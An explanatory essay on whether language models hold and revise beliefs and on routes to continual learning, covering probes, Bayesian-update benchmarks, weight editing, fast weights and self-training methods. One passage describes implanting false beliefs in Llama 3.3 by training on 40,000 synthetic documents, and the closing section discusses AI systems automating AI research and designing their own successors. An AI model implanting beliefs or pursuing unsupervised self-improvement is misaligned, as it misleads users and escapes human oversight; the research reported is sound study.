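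Shai and colleagues trained small Transformers on the output of two more complicated machines. For each sequence, they calculated the probabilities an ideal reader would assign to the machine's possible hidden states, and a linear probe recovered those probabilities from the activations. When they shuffled one machine's probabilities across sequences, the probe could no longer recover them, so the fitting procedure had not produced the original result.

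One of the machines prints two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Because the second digit doesn't depend on the first, a network that tracked only the next token could discard the first digit after reading it, but it could not then predict the third. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between the ideal reader's beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The match with next-token predictions was much weaker, at 0.31.

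Next-token training can therefore teach a network to track hidden facts about the source of its text. But these networks were tiny, and a position in a cycle is far simpler than a belief about medicine.

Slocum and colleagues probed the activations of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. When a persuasive prompt contained a false claim, the model often used the claim in its answers, but its activations still differed from those for facts it had learned in training. A model's answers can therefore differ from what its activations represent as true.

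A probe shows that the network contains the information but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the belief inside the network and see whether the answers change, as a later experiment on flight recommendations did.

### How consistent authors can produce an inconsistent model

A model learns from millions of authors who disagree, so its beliefs can be inconsistent even if each author's are consistent. Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma.

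| | The drug works | The drug is safe | The drug works and is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Author 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each author's view is consistent. A model that gave the most common answer to each question would output that the drug is effective, that it is safe, and that it is not both.

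Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, simulated groups of authors, each with a consistent opinion about how to rank a set of items, and had them write arguments in a simple artificial language. Transformers trained on these texts formed beliefs roughly in proportion to how many authors held them. The models' contradictions were about as frequent and severe as those in the groups' combined opinions.

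The researchers then had each model write out what followed from a few of its beliefs and trained it on the result. Repeating this made the models' beliefs much more consistent. This is a small-scale version of what Hinton proposes. Akyürek and colleagues later applied a similar idea to a real language model.

It isn't clear how many of the contradictions in large models come from disagreement among authors. Betz and Richardson mention an older model that placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. Hardly any author thinks Paris is north of Warsaw, so disagreement probably doesn't explain that contradiction.

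The contradiction in the drug example also arises only because the model rounds each belief to yes or no, whichever is more likely. As probabilities, its beliefs would be 67% that the drug works, 67% that it is safe and 33% that it is both, which are consistent. A model that tracked its uncertainty could learn from authors who disagree without contradicting itself.

### One update, worked through

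Bayes' theorem gives a standard for how far evidence should move a belief. Suppose a model is 80% confident that a museum opens on Mondays. Someone phones on a Monday and nobody answers. If that happens 20% of the time when the museum is open and 80% of the time when it is closed, the silence is four times likelier if the belief is false. The new probability that the museum is open is:

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

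The model's confidence should fall to 50%. Staying at 80% would mean the evidence had no effect, and dropping to 10% would mean it had too much. The model should also no longer recommend a Monday visit as confidently as before.

The theorem also implies that a good reasoner can't expect in advance to become more confident, so a model that predictably does so is making a mistake. Before the call, there is a 32% chance that nobody will answer, which would lower the model's confidence to 50%, and a 68% chance that someone will answer, which would raise it to 94%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is 80%, the same as the model's confidence before the call.

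### Resistance to contrary evidence

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models on 900 generated conversations about invented things with names such as Kitylu, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Each conversation starts with general rules and then adds one fact at a time. For example, a model might conclude from a rule that an object has some property and then learn that the object is an exception. After each new fact, the researchers asked whether the conclusion still held, and a program worked out the right answer from the rules.

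When GPT-5.1 in its standard mode had just accepted the conclusion, it gave the right answer about 97% of the time if the next fact supported that conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time if the next fact defeated it. The table shows this difference in percentage points for problems where general rules have exceptions and for problems where members of a category inherit its properties unless something blocks them. The last column shows the share of cases with exceptions in which a model kept its first answer even though the right answer had changed.

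| Model | Difference, rules with exceptions | Difference, inherited properties | Kept its first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, standard mode | 94 | 25 | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model | 67 | 0 | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 67 | 30 | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 1 | 7 | 3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 | 5% |

The two Qwen3 results are the most informative because they come from the same weights. With reasoning switched on, the model handled contrary evidence almost as well as supporting evidence. The existing weights were enough for it to revise its answers, but it did so reliably only when it wrote out its reasoning first.

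Reasoning didn't help GPT-5-mini as consistently. On problems with exceptions, it correctly classified a contrary fact as weakening the conclusion 95% of the time but changed its answer only 20% of the time. Part of this gap may be due to wording, since in ordinary English a fact can weaken a conclusion without overturning it. GPT-5-mini also rarely kept its first answer to the end, so it must often have corrected that answer later.

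The order of the questions strongly affected the results. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact before asking about the conclusion, the difference for Qwen3-32B without reasoning rose from 67 to 82 points, and for one of the Gemma models it rose from about zero to 26. A model with a settled way of revising beliefs should not be this sensitive to question order.

*DeltaLogic* (2026) changed single premises in logic problems and found that some small models failed by keeping the old answer, while others failed by saying they were uncertain.

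### Updates of the wrong size

When evidence makes a claim more or less likely without settling it, models usually adjust their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models by showing them up to 100 flips of a biased coin and measuring the probability they gave to heads on the next flip. If a coin lands heads 75 times in 100, the ideal estimate is 76/102, or about 75%, assuming that every bias was equally likely at the start. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far toward 0 or 100%.

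The models also had to infer which of four types a film viewer belonged to and predict the viewer's rating of a new film. Their scores measured how far their probabilities were from those of an ideal reasoner, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the viewer's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the rating. The larger model had better beliefs about the viewer but made worse use of them in its prediction. Some distance is unavoidable, because the ideal reasoner had fuller information about each type than the models did.

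*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in science. On average, every model became more confident in a hypothesis after supporting results and less confident after contrary ones, but by widely differing amounts. The order of the evidence can matter too. According to the review *Everything Is Prediction*, rearranging the examples in a prompt changes a model's predictions, which shouldn't happen if the order carries no information.

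Scale seems to help models update their beliefs on evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' theorem more closely. The larger models' overconfidence in the coin test may come from training after pretraining, which other studies suggest makes models overconfident.

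### Beliefs that harden or drift

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the fact that a good reasoner can't predict which way its own confidence will move. They had six models reason step by step about future events, debates from an online forum and papers submitted to a conference. A second model estimated their confidence at each step. He and colleagues then fitted this line:

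change in confidence = M × starting confidence + constant

M would be zero for a Bayesian reasoner. A positive M means the model tends to move toward the side it already favored. M was positive in 51 of the 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.10 for the forum debates, so at each step a claim that started at 80% gained about 6 points relative to one that started at 20%.

A model whose first answers were too cautious would also get a positive M, and in that case it would be right to grow more confident. But setups with larger values of M produced worse forecasts of real events, so the growing confidence was probably unjustified there. (He and colleagues found no such link for the conference papers.)

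This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 result, in which reasoning made a model better at changing its answer, but the tasks were different. Sadhu and colleagues' problems have definite rules, so careful reasoning leads to the right answer. For a political opinion or a forecast, a model can find arguments for either side, and it tends to find them for the side it started on. DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason through RL, had a positive M in all nine of its step-by-step setups, although the study did not examine RL training systematically.

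Debating another model can also change a model's stated positions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) compared models' answers to questions about moral dilemmas and safety before and after ten rounds of debate. GPT-5's stated positions shifted by 54.7%, and by 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. Claude 4 Sonnet's shifted by 24.9% after a debate. Reading usually had a smaller effect, but Grok 4's answers on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read long texts.

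These questions have no agreed answers, so the shifts aren't necessarily errors. *BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes revision, which external evidence causes, from drift, which comes from the model's own bias. Samanta and colleagues report a clearer case of drift. They gave models accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the person telling the story was at fault. The models were less likely to blame that person when a simulated person told the story in conversation than when the models read the same facts as a plain report.

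All of these changes depend on the text in the prompt, so a new conversation starts from the original beliefs, without the drift or any good revisions.

### Changing beliefs in the weights

Developers can make a lasting change by editing the weights. Some methods alter only the weights that connect a subject to a fact. Researchers test these methods with RippleEdits, a set of questions that checks whether an edit also changes the facts that depend on the edited one. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the questions with an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports how one leading method, AlphaEdit, performed on 100 edits.

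| What the question tests | Example | Correct after AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact under another name | Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? | 100% |
| A fact about the new sibling | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 48% |
| An indirect description of Prince | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% |

AlphaEdit also answered only 21% of the questions about other logical consequences correctly, so the edit changed the model's answer about Prince without changing much of what depends on it. The numbers are rough because there were only 100 edits, but the pattern is common. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that direct edits score below 50% on average on such tests, and that larger models do better.

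Training on a large amount of text works better. Slocum and colleagues had a model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, from an imaginary world in which a false claim was true. They then trained Llama 3.3 on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For most of the 24 claims they tested, the trained model used the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged. When a belief came only from a prompt, the model often abandoned it after another model argued against it.

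The method had trouble with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the cube when it solved physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a text that made the same claim, it identified the claim as false. The model seems to have held both the old and new beliefs, and the wording of the task determined which one it used.

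These models also kept many false beliefs when an opponent pointed out the contradictions those beliefs caused. Giving a reasoning model more time to think didn't reliably help it find the false beliefs either. But 40,000 documents that agree are strong evidence, and someone who had read them all might also doubt a single opponent. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model can find its errors just by thinking for longer, at least when those errors are consistent with each other.

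### Training a model to update

The most encouraging results come from teaching models to revise their beliefs. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated customer in each of five rounds. After each round, the model was told which flight the customer preferred, so it could gradually infer how much they cared about price, duration, stops and departure time.

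Google's Gemma 2 9B chose correctly 37% of the time after the first round and still 37% after the fifth, while random guessing would give 33%. Neither asking it to reason step by step nor adding more rounds helped much. A program that applied Bayes' theorem exactly improved from 58% to 81% over the same rounds.

The researchers then trained Gemma to imitate that program, including its mistakes in early rounds, when it had little evidence. Gemma reached 76% by the fifth round, but only 61% when trained on the customer's actual choices, which were always correct. Gemma learned more from the program's imperfect guesses because they showed how confident a reasoner should be at each stage. It also became better at recommending hotels and products in a web shop, although it had trained only on flights.

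People scored 47% in the fifth round, when 81% was possible. Llama 3 70B scored 58% without any special training. This test doesn't show that people revise their beliefs better than models, though they may in daily life.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, used linear probes to recover the customer's likely preferences from the middle layers of both the model trained to imitate the Bayesian program and the one trained on correct answers. To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers replaced part of the activations with the typical pattern for a different preference, then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian-trained model got this right 77% of the time and the other model 52%, where chance is 50%.

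The effect also depended on the layer where the belief was changed. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but changing it did not affect the recommendation.

In another test, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the beliefs that the probes had found to a simple program, which chose the best flight based on them. For the Bayesian-trained model, the program agreed with the ideal recommendation 86% of the time, only slightly more than the model itself at 84%. For the model trained on correct answers, the program reached 78% and the model only 69%. Training on correct answers had therefore produced useful beliefs that the model didn't fully act on.

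This kind of teaching requires an ideal reasoner for the model to imitate, and researchers can build one only for small, well-defined problems. The flight task had 624 possible customers. The transfer to hotels and shopping suggests models learn something more general, but nobody has shown that this learning extends to the beliefs a scientist or doctor has to revise.

### A missing ability or an unreliable one

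The evidence suggests that current models can revise their beliefs within a conversation, but not reliably. Qwen3 became able to do so just by writing out its reasoning, and ordinary fine-tuning doubled Gemma's score. Neither could have happened if the models lacked the underlying ability. The long mathematical proofs of 2026 would also be hard to explain if models could never abandon a wrong step. Most of the tests used small models or models from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may well revise more reliably.

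They would still have trouble making a revision last, because their weights also stay fixed during use. A model can save a correction in a file, and for a simple fact that may be enough. But the old belief is still in the weights and can override the correction each time the model reads it. Slocum and colleagues found that this often happened to beliefs supplied in a prompt, although those beliefs were false and a true correction would be supported by evidence. The file also doesn't update the other beliefs that depend on the old one, so the model has to work out the consequences again in each session.

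Changing the weights avoids both problems in principle. But in the editing experiments, people chose the new belief, and the method that worked needed tens of thousands of documents. Betz and Richardson's models came closer to revising themselves, since they trained on their own reasoning and became more consistent, but they worked only in a simple artificial language.

Current methods can therefore produce models that hold beliefs and sometimes revise them well. But they don't yet provide a dependable way of incorporating a correction from a conversation, and all its implications, into a model's weights.

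## What an algorithmic breakthrough would have to do

Researchers often call the missing ability "continual learning", which is loose enough that many methods can claim part of it. A breakthrough would have to meet five conditions, all of which researchers can test:

1. The model learns a new fact from one or two statements of it, or a new skill from about as many examples as a person needs.
2. It carries the change through to its consequences, so it also answers questions that depend on the new fact.
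3. Its answers to unrelated questions stay the same, even after thousands of changes.
4. The change lasts into new sessions, with no reminder in the prompt.
5. The method's advantage over existing ones grows as developers use more compute.

Putting a fact in the prompt can meet the first three requirements until the session ends, and ordinary training can make a change last, but meeting all five requirements together is harder.

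### Twenty facts in a row

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby et al., 2026) tested several of these conditions at once. The researchers invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They trained a small Qwen3 model on twenty of them, one after another, and then asked it about the first nineteen.

A model answered 1% of the questions correctly when it was taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, and 46% when it was taught with 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. The original model scored 91% with the fact in its prompt, although under more lenient grading.

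Repetition mostly taught the model to recite facts. It could state Zorvathine's melting point but fail to infer that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. Right after training, it mentioned the relevant fact 26–28 percentage points more often than it used the fact correctly. Varied examples reduced that gap to 3–4 points.

The model retained an old fact better when the researchers taught later facts with varied examples instead of repetition. It answered 44–48% of questions about the original fact after learning ten more facts from varied examples, compared with 8–9% after learning ten by repetition. How the researchers had taught the original fact made no clear difference.

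Some of the forgotten facts were still in the weights. When the model failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. Part of the problem may therefore be retrieving stored knowledge.

Even the better result falls far short of what a new employee can do on their first morning. It also required 24 examples per fact, all written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.

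### Why revising one belief disturbs others

A small fast-weight memory shows why learning and retention conflict. It stores each belief as a key, which identifies what the belief is about, and a value, which is the answer. Multiplying the memory's weights W by a key k gives the current answer, Wk.

The simplest way to store a new value v is to add it to the memory, but old values then stay there too. *FG²-GDN* (2026) notes that this causes growing interference over long texts. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, replaced addition with a version of the delta rule, which *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces to work by Widrow and Hoff in 1960:

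W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

The term v − Wk is the error in the current answer, and β sets how much of that error to correct. The factor kᵀ applies the correction along the direction of the key.

Suppose the memory starts empty, with W = (0, 0), and β is 1. Storing the value 1 under the key (1, 0) gives W = (1, 0). If the value is then revised to −1, the error is −1 − 1 = −2, and the rule changes W to (−1, 0). Plain addition would change it to (0, 0).

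| Key | Answer before the revision | After plain addition | After the delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the revised belief | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1), no overlap with it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8), partial overlap | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

Addition stores the sum of the old and new values, which is zero here. The delta rule replaces the old value exactly and doesn't change the answer for (0, 1), but it shifts the answer for (0.6, 0.8) by −1.2, which is the error (−2) times the overlap between the keys (0.6).

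Whether the shift is an improvement depends on what the keys mean. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model that has to learn that Britain's prime minister is Rishi Sunak, not Boris Johnson. The model should also change its answer about the prime minister's wife, but not its answer about who was prime minister in 2020. If the keys for both questions overlap equally with the key for the revised fact, the delta rule shifts both answers by the same amount. If neither key overlaps with it, the 2020 answer stays correct, but the answer about the wife is not updated.

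Suppose 0.6 was the right answer for (0.6, 0.8). Writing it back changes the answer for (1, 0) from −1 to −0.28. Alternating between the two corrections eventually gets both right, with W = (−1, 1.5), but the answer for (0, 1) is then 1.5 instead of 0. Two weights can hold only two independent answers. A larger memory has more room, but any memory of fixed size can fill up. A smaller β doesn't help much, because setting it to 0.5 halves the disturbance but moves the revised belief only from 1 to 0 instead of to −1.

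*Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) shows that the delta rule is one step of gradient descent, the method behind ordinary training, so ordinary training faces the same conflict. But overlap can't fully explain forgetting in a deep network. O'Neill and colleagues pushed successive updates toward directions that overlapped less, and the average overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, where 1 means identical. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%. The updates had barely overlapped to begin with, at least by that measure, so something else must have caused much of the forgetting.

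Full-sized training methods show the same tension. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight of them on an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model. In one, called self-distillation, the model learns new material while also matching the predictions of its previous version. It was the only method to finish a sequence of three unrelated tasks at or above its starting score on each. But distillation methods had trouble replacing facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, which the paper calls "catastrophic memorizing". This is probably because matching the previous version also preserves its outdated answers. RL was best at updating facts but was sensitive to noise in the scores.

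### Fast weights and test-time training

Researchers have already built language models with fast weights. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) lists several language-model designs that use the delta rule, including Gated DeltaNet, which also lets the whole memory fade. Moonshot has tested Gated DeltaNet at large scale in its Kimi Linear model. Zhang and colleagues separately control how fast the memory learns and how fast it fades. Their models were competitive at predicting text and better than earlier designs at adding numbers longer than those in training.

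Fast weights can also track something that keeps changing. If β is 2 and the new value is always 0, each write flips the sign of the stored answer, so the sign shows whether a switch has moved an odd or even number of times. Ordinary Transformers do badly at such tasks.

In test-time training, a model keeps training on a document as it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses a Transformer that can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model adjusts some of its weights to predict those tokens better, which compresses older text into the weights. The weights that change are all in the last quarter of the network's blocks, and each of these blocks has an extra layer that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

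Training an existing model on the text as it reads helps very little, so Tandon and colleagues prepare the starting weights during pretraining. They let the model update itself on each document, measure its loss along the way, and adjust the starting weights so that future updates work better. In a toy version with no attention, this nearly matched a Transformer with full attention, while the version without this preparation barely beat a model with no memory.

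In a model with 3 billion weights, the method had a lower loss than full attention on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and read the longest ones 2.7 times faster. It did much worse at recalling details. When the researchers hid a passkey in a text of 128,000 tokens, the model found it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Tandon and colleagues point out that people also remember the ideas of a lecture and forget its exact words, but a model has to recall a particular number to correct it reliably.

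The method also fails the conditions on persistence and scale. The model starts each document from the same weights, so it keeps nothing it learned from earlier ones. Above about 760 million weights, its loss fell with more training compute at roughly the same rate as a full-attention model's.

Newer work addresses parts of this. *ParaTTT* (2026) uses the delta rule to erase outdated information from multi-layer memories. *Double-Take* (2026) tries to increase how much these memories can hold, but notes that a fixed-size memory doesn't automatically recall more as the text gets longer.

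### Google's Nested Learning

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares today's models to people with a form of amnesia who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. A Transformer's attention responds to every token, while its other layers never change after training. The proposed design, Hope, adds update speeds between these two extremes. Blocks of weights that update often learn and forget quickly, while those that update rarely keep what they learn for longer, so a slower block may still have what a faster one has lost. Another part of the network learns its own update rule, including how strongly to respond to each token.

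In the most relevant test, Behrouz and colleagues gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that few people speak, and asked them to translate both into English. A Llama 3 model that learned from its prompt translated well when it studied each language separately, but much worse when it studied one after the other. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory, built on the same kind of model, lost almost no performance by comparison.

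They also trained Hope from scratch at two sizes. With 760 million weights, it averaged 52.3% on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 50.1% for a Transformer. With 1.3 billion weights and more training text, the scores were 58.0% and 53.4%, so Hope's lead grew from 2.2 to 4.6 points. Its advantage in loss changed less consistently, shrinking from 0.26 to 0.22 on Wikipedia text but growing from 0.19 to 0.56 on passages from novels. Two small models are too few to show whether the advantage grows with scale.

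Hope also struggles with exact recall. When a text of 16,000 tokens contained several similar items, Hope found the right one 15% of the time, compared with 61% for the Transformer. A version of Hope that kept full attention also scored 61%, so a model can have both kinds of memory if the developer accepts the extra computation that attention requires.

Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved forgetting in general. They regard it as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room for new information. The two-weight memory has the same problem.

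### Models that write their own lessons

O'Neill and colleagues needed another model to write varied examples. In Deductive Closure Training, which Akyürek and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes its own. Given a statement, it generates others that follow from it or contradict it. It then estimates how likely each one is to be true, picks the most probable combination without contradictions, and trains on the statements it accepted.

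Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to the claim that Meiji was modern Japan's first emperor and 60% to the claim that he was Japan's last. The two claims can't both be true. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for accepting only the first claim and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for accepting only the second. The model therefore keeps the first claim and rejects the second. If it had been more confident in the false claim, it would have rejected the true one.

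This is the closest test so far of Hinton's idea that a model could learn from its own contradictions. With no outside data, the method raised Llama 2's accuracy at judging factual claims from 72% to 84%. When given pairs of contradictory claims, the model called both true 19% of the time, down from 34%. However, training only on claims that the model had generated and already considered likely raised accuracy to 80%, so reasoning about consistency may have added only a few points.

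The method also helps a model apply a correction to related facts. After 10 edits, Llama 2 answered up to 42% of questions about their consequences, compared with 1% after ordinary training on the edits alone. After 1,000 edits, the figures were 15% and 4%. A model that had learned the name of a celebrity's parent could name that parent's child 48% of the time, up from 2%. The method derives only one layer of implications, so the model can still miss a consequence several steps away.

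Akyürek and colleagues conclude that some factual errors come from limits of the training algorithm rather than of the data. Their results support this, because the new answers came from information the model already had.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, went further and used RL to teach a model to write better training material for itself. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes several sets of implications. SEAL trains a separate copy of the model on each set, tests the copies without the passage, and then trains the model to write more sets like the one that worked best. The researchers tested SEAL on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

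| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly without the passage |
|---|---|
| No new material | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before RL | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own implications, after RL | 47.0% |

The model learned almost nothing from training on the passage itself, but a good deal from training on its own restatement of it. After two rounds of RL, its restatements were about as useful for training as those of a much stronger model. When Zweiger and colleagues trained on 200 passages together, their method, SEAL, still reached 43.8% accuracy.

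But accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as the model made more edits. *STABLE* (2025) tries to limit this by testing each edit before accepting it, but the test may also block corrections the model needs. SEAL is also slow to train, since evaluating one set of implications takes 30–45 seconds. Fifty passages with five sets each would take two to three hours if evaluated one at a time. Someone also has to supply questions with known answers for each passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest the model could write these itself, but its scores would then depend on its own judgment of what is correct.

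### LeCun's world models

The methods above start from a network that predicts text. LeCun's alternative, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, predicts how a situation will change. An encoder turns a video frame x into a short list of numbers that describes it. A predictor takes those numbers and an action a, and estimates the encoder's description of the next frame, y. Training reduces the difference:

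error = ‖predictor(encoder(x), a) − encoder(y)‖²

The network doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. But it could reach zero error by giving every frame the same description, so developers have to prevent this with extra measures. The system plans by testing possible actions in the predictor and picking those that should bring it closest to its goal.

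Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) used little robot data, but it first learned from more than a million hours of video. Meta then kept the encoder fixed and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The system could pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, with success rates of 65–80%.

World models have an advantage in working out the consequences of a new fact. If a robot learns that a surface is slippery, every plan it computes with the updated predictor can account for this. But the network still has to learn that fact without damaging its other predictions, and a joint-embedding design doesn't solve that problem. No one has shown that such a model can match language models in subjects like law or medicine, where most knowledge is in text.

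### Whether context, notes and RL are enough

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks the current approach already leads to continual learning. In an April 2026 interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*), he agreed that continual learning is the goal but said he was "a little confused" by the movement to pursue it separately. In his view, the point of GPT models since GPT-3 has been to learn from their prompts, and RL teaches them to do this more efficiently. He said that scaling pretraining and RL had brought the most progress so far, though he also expected to need more ideas. He advised most companies against training their own models, because learning from examples in a prompt takes even less data than RL.

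Long prompts can hold a lot of experience. At Dwarkesh Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a year of full-time work contains about 4 million words, a few times what fits in a prompt of a million tokens. The model could save the most useful parts in files and read them when needed. This doesn't change the weights, so it can't damage the model's other knowledge.

Patel had made the opposing case in 2025, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. No student would learn to play, however good the instructions became. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its suggestions become useful after about four paragraphs, once it has seen his corrections, but it loses that understanding of his style by the next session.

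Mowshowitz replies that Patel could give the model a collection of past corrections at the start of each session. He also notes that employers spend years training people, but hardly anyone has put comparable effort into an AI system for one job. These answers are good for a writing style, which examples can convey, but weaker for skills that people can't easily put into words. Mowshowitz is still confident that, with enough work, he could program a robot to play the saxophone.

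The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes a position between them. He suspects that people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well or badly and adjusting, which is a kind of RL. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree. If he is right, better RL could be enough, though learning much more from each attempt would itself be a large algorithmic advance.

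Recent experiments give mixed support to Pachocki's view. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, an automatically improved prompt raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the method moved on to biology. Prompts alone were insufficient in most of the paper's settings. The Llama 3 model in the translation test also had trouble learning two languages in sequence from its prompt. However, both experiments used models of 8 billion weights or fewer. Pachocki expects larger models with more RL to learn better from prompts, and neither study tested that.

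A cruder option is to retrain a model every day or week on recordings of its work, mixing in old material to protect existing skills, much as alternating corrections repaired the two-weight memory. This would make changes last without a new algorithm, but each correction would need many examples and some would arrive late. Pachocki is probably right that existing methods will be enough for jobs in which a few pages of notes capture most of what matters. The case for a new algorithm is stronger for jobs in which a worker has to build up skill over months.

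### What a breakthrough would look like in measurements

An impressive result in one experiment doesn't necessarily make a new method a breakthrough. In the scaling law, the error from limited data is B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. Suppose one new method halves B, and another raises β from 0.37 to 0.45 but performs the same as the standard method at a billion tokens. The table shows how much less text each new method would need to match the standard one.

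| Text the standard method uses | Saving from halving B | Saving from raising β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 6.5-fold | None |
| 100 billion tokens | 6.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 10 trillion tokens | 6.5-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 100 trillion tokens | 6.5-fold | 7.7-fold |

A laboratory that tested only at a billion tokens would reject the method that eventually saves more. Researchers therefore have to compare the old and new methods at several scales, with well-chosen settings for both, and see whether the new method's curve is steeper. The Transformer passed such a test against the LSTM when researchers plotted loss against compute. Neither test-time training nor Kim and colleagues' ensembles have passed one so far.

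Even the steeper curve in the table is far from human efficiency. A method that only matches today's methods at a billion tokens would need a β of about 1.5, four times today's value, to match their performance at 10 trillion tokens with a thousandth of the text. A learner that efficient would probably also have to be much better on small datasets.

Pretraining loss could also miss a breakthrough in belief revision, because it measures a model before anyone has corrected it. Researchers should plot a second curve showing how performance on an unfamiliar skill rises with the number of examples, and repeat the measurement after 20, 200 and 2,000 other changes to the model. They should count examples written by a stronger model as data, since otherwise a method can look efficient when the stronger model has done much of the learning. They should look for a method that lets a model learn its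 hundredth new skill from fewer examples than its first while retaining the other ninety-nine, and whose lead over the standard method grows at each larger model size.

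## How fast a better learning algorithm could be found

No one has replaced the Transformer at the frontier since 2017, and no one has yet built a learner that meets all five conditions for a breakthrough. At that pace, a much better learning algorithm could be many years away. People who expect one sooner mostly think AI systems will find it.

### Automating AI research first

Transformer describes the plan that optimists about AI progress have in mind. Developers would first use today's data-hungry methods to build a model that is very good at programming and AI research. Within months, copies of that model would design a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does. The new algorithm would then learn other kinds of work, mostly from synthetic data and a small amount of real-world experience.

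Under this plan, a developer needs examples of only one job, AI research, which its own staff already do. With present methods, it would need examples of every job. Forethought points out that an AI company can see where a model goes wrong at AI research, and that it already employs the experts who could write demonstrations and tests.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it does not know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people.

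Tom Reed doubts the second half of the plan. He told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at coming up with new paradigms. A model that learned from thousands of examples of ordinary research should be good at ordinary research, but the plan depends on it finding a way to fix its own main weakness.

Forethought replies that human learning proves such an algorithm is possible, and that AI systems could search for one in several ways at once. They could try to improve pretraining, learning from prompts, or synthetic data, or look for something entirely new. But Forethought also says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language-model training has improved so far, so there is no known trend to extrapolate.

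### Pachocki's forecast for 2027

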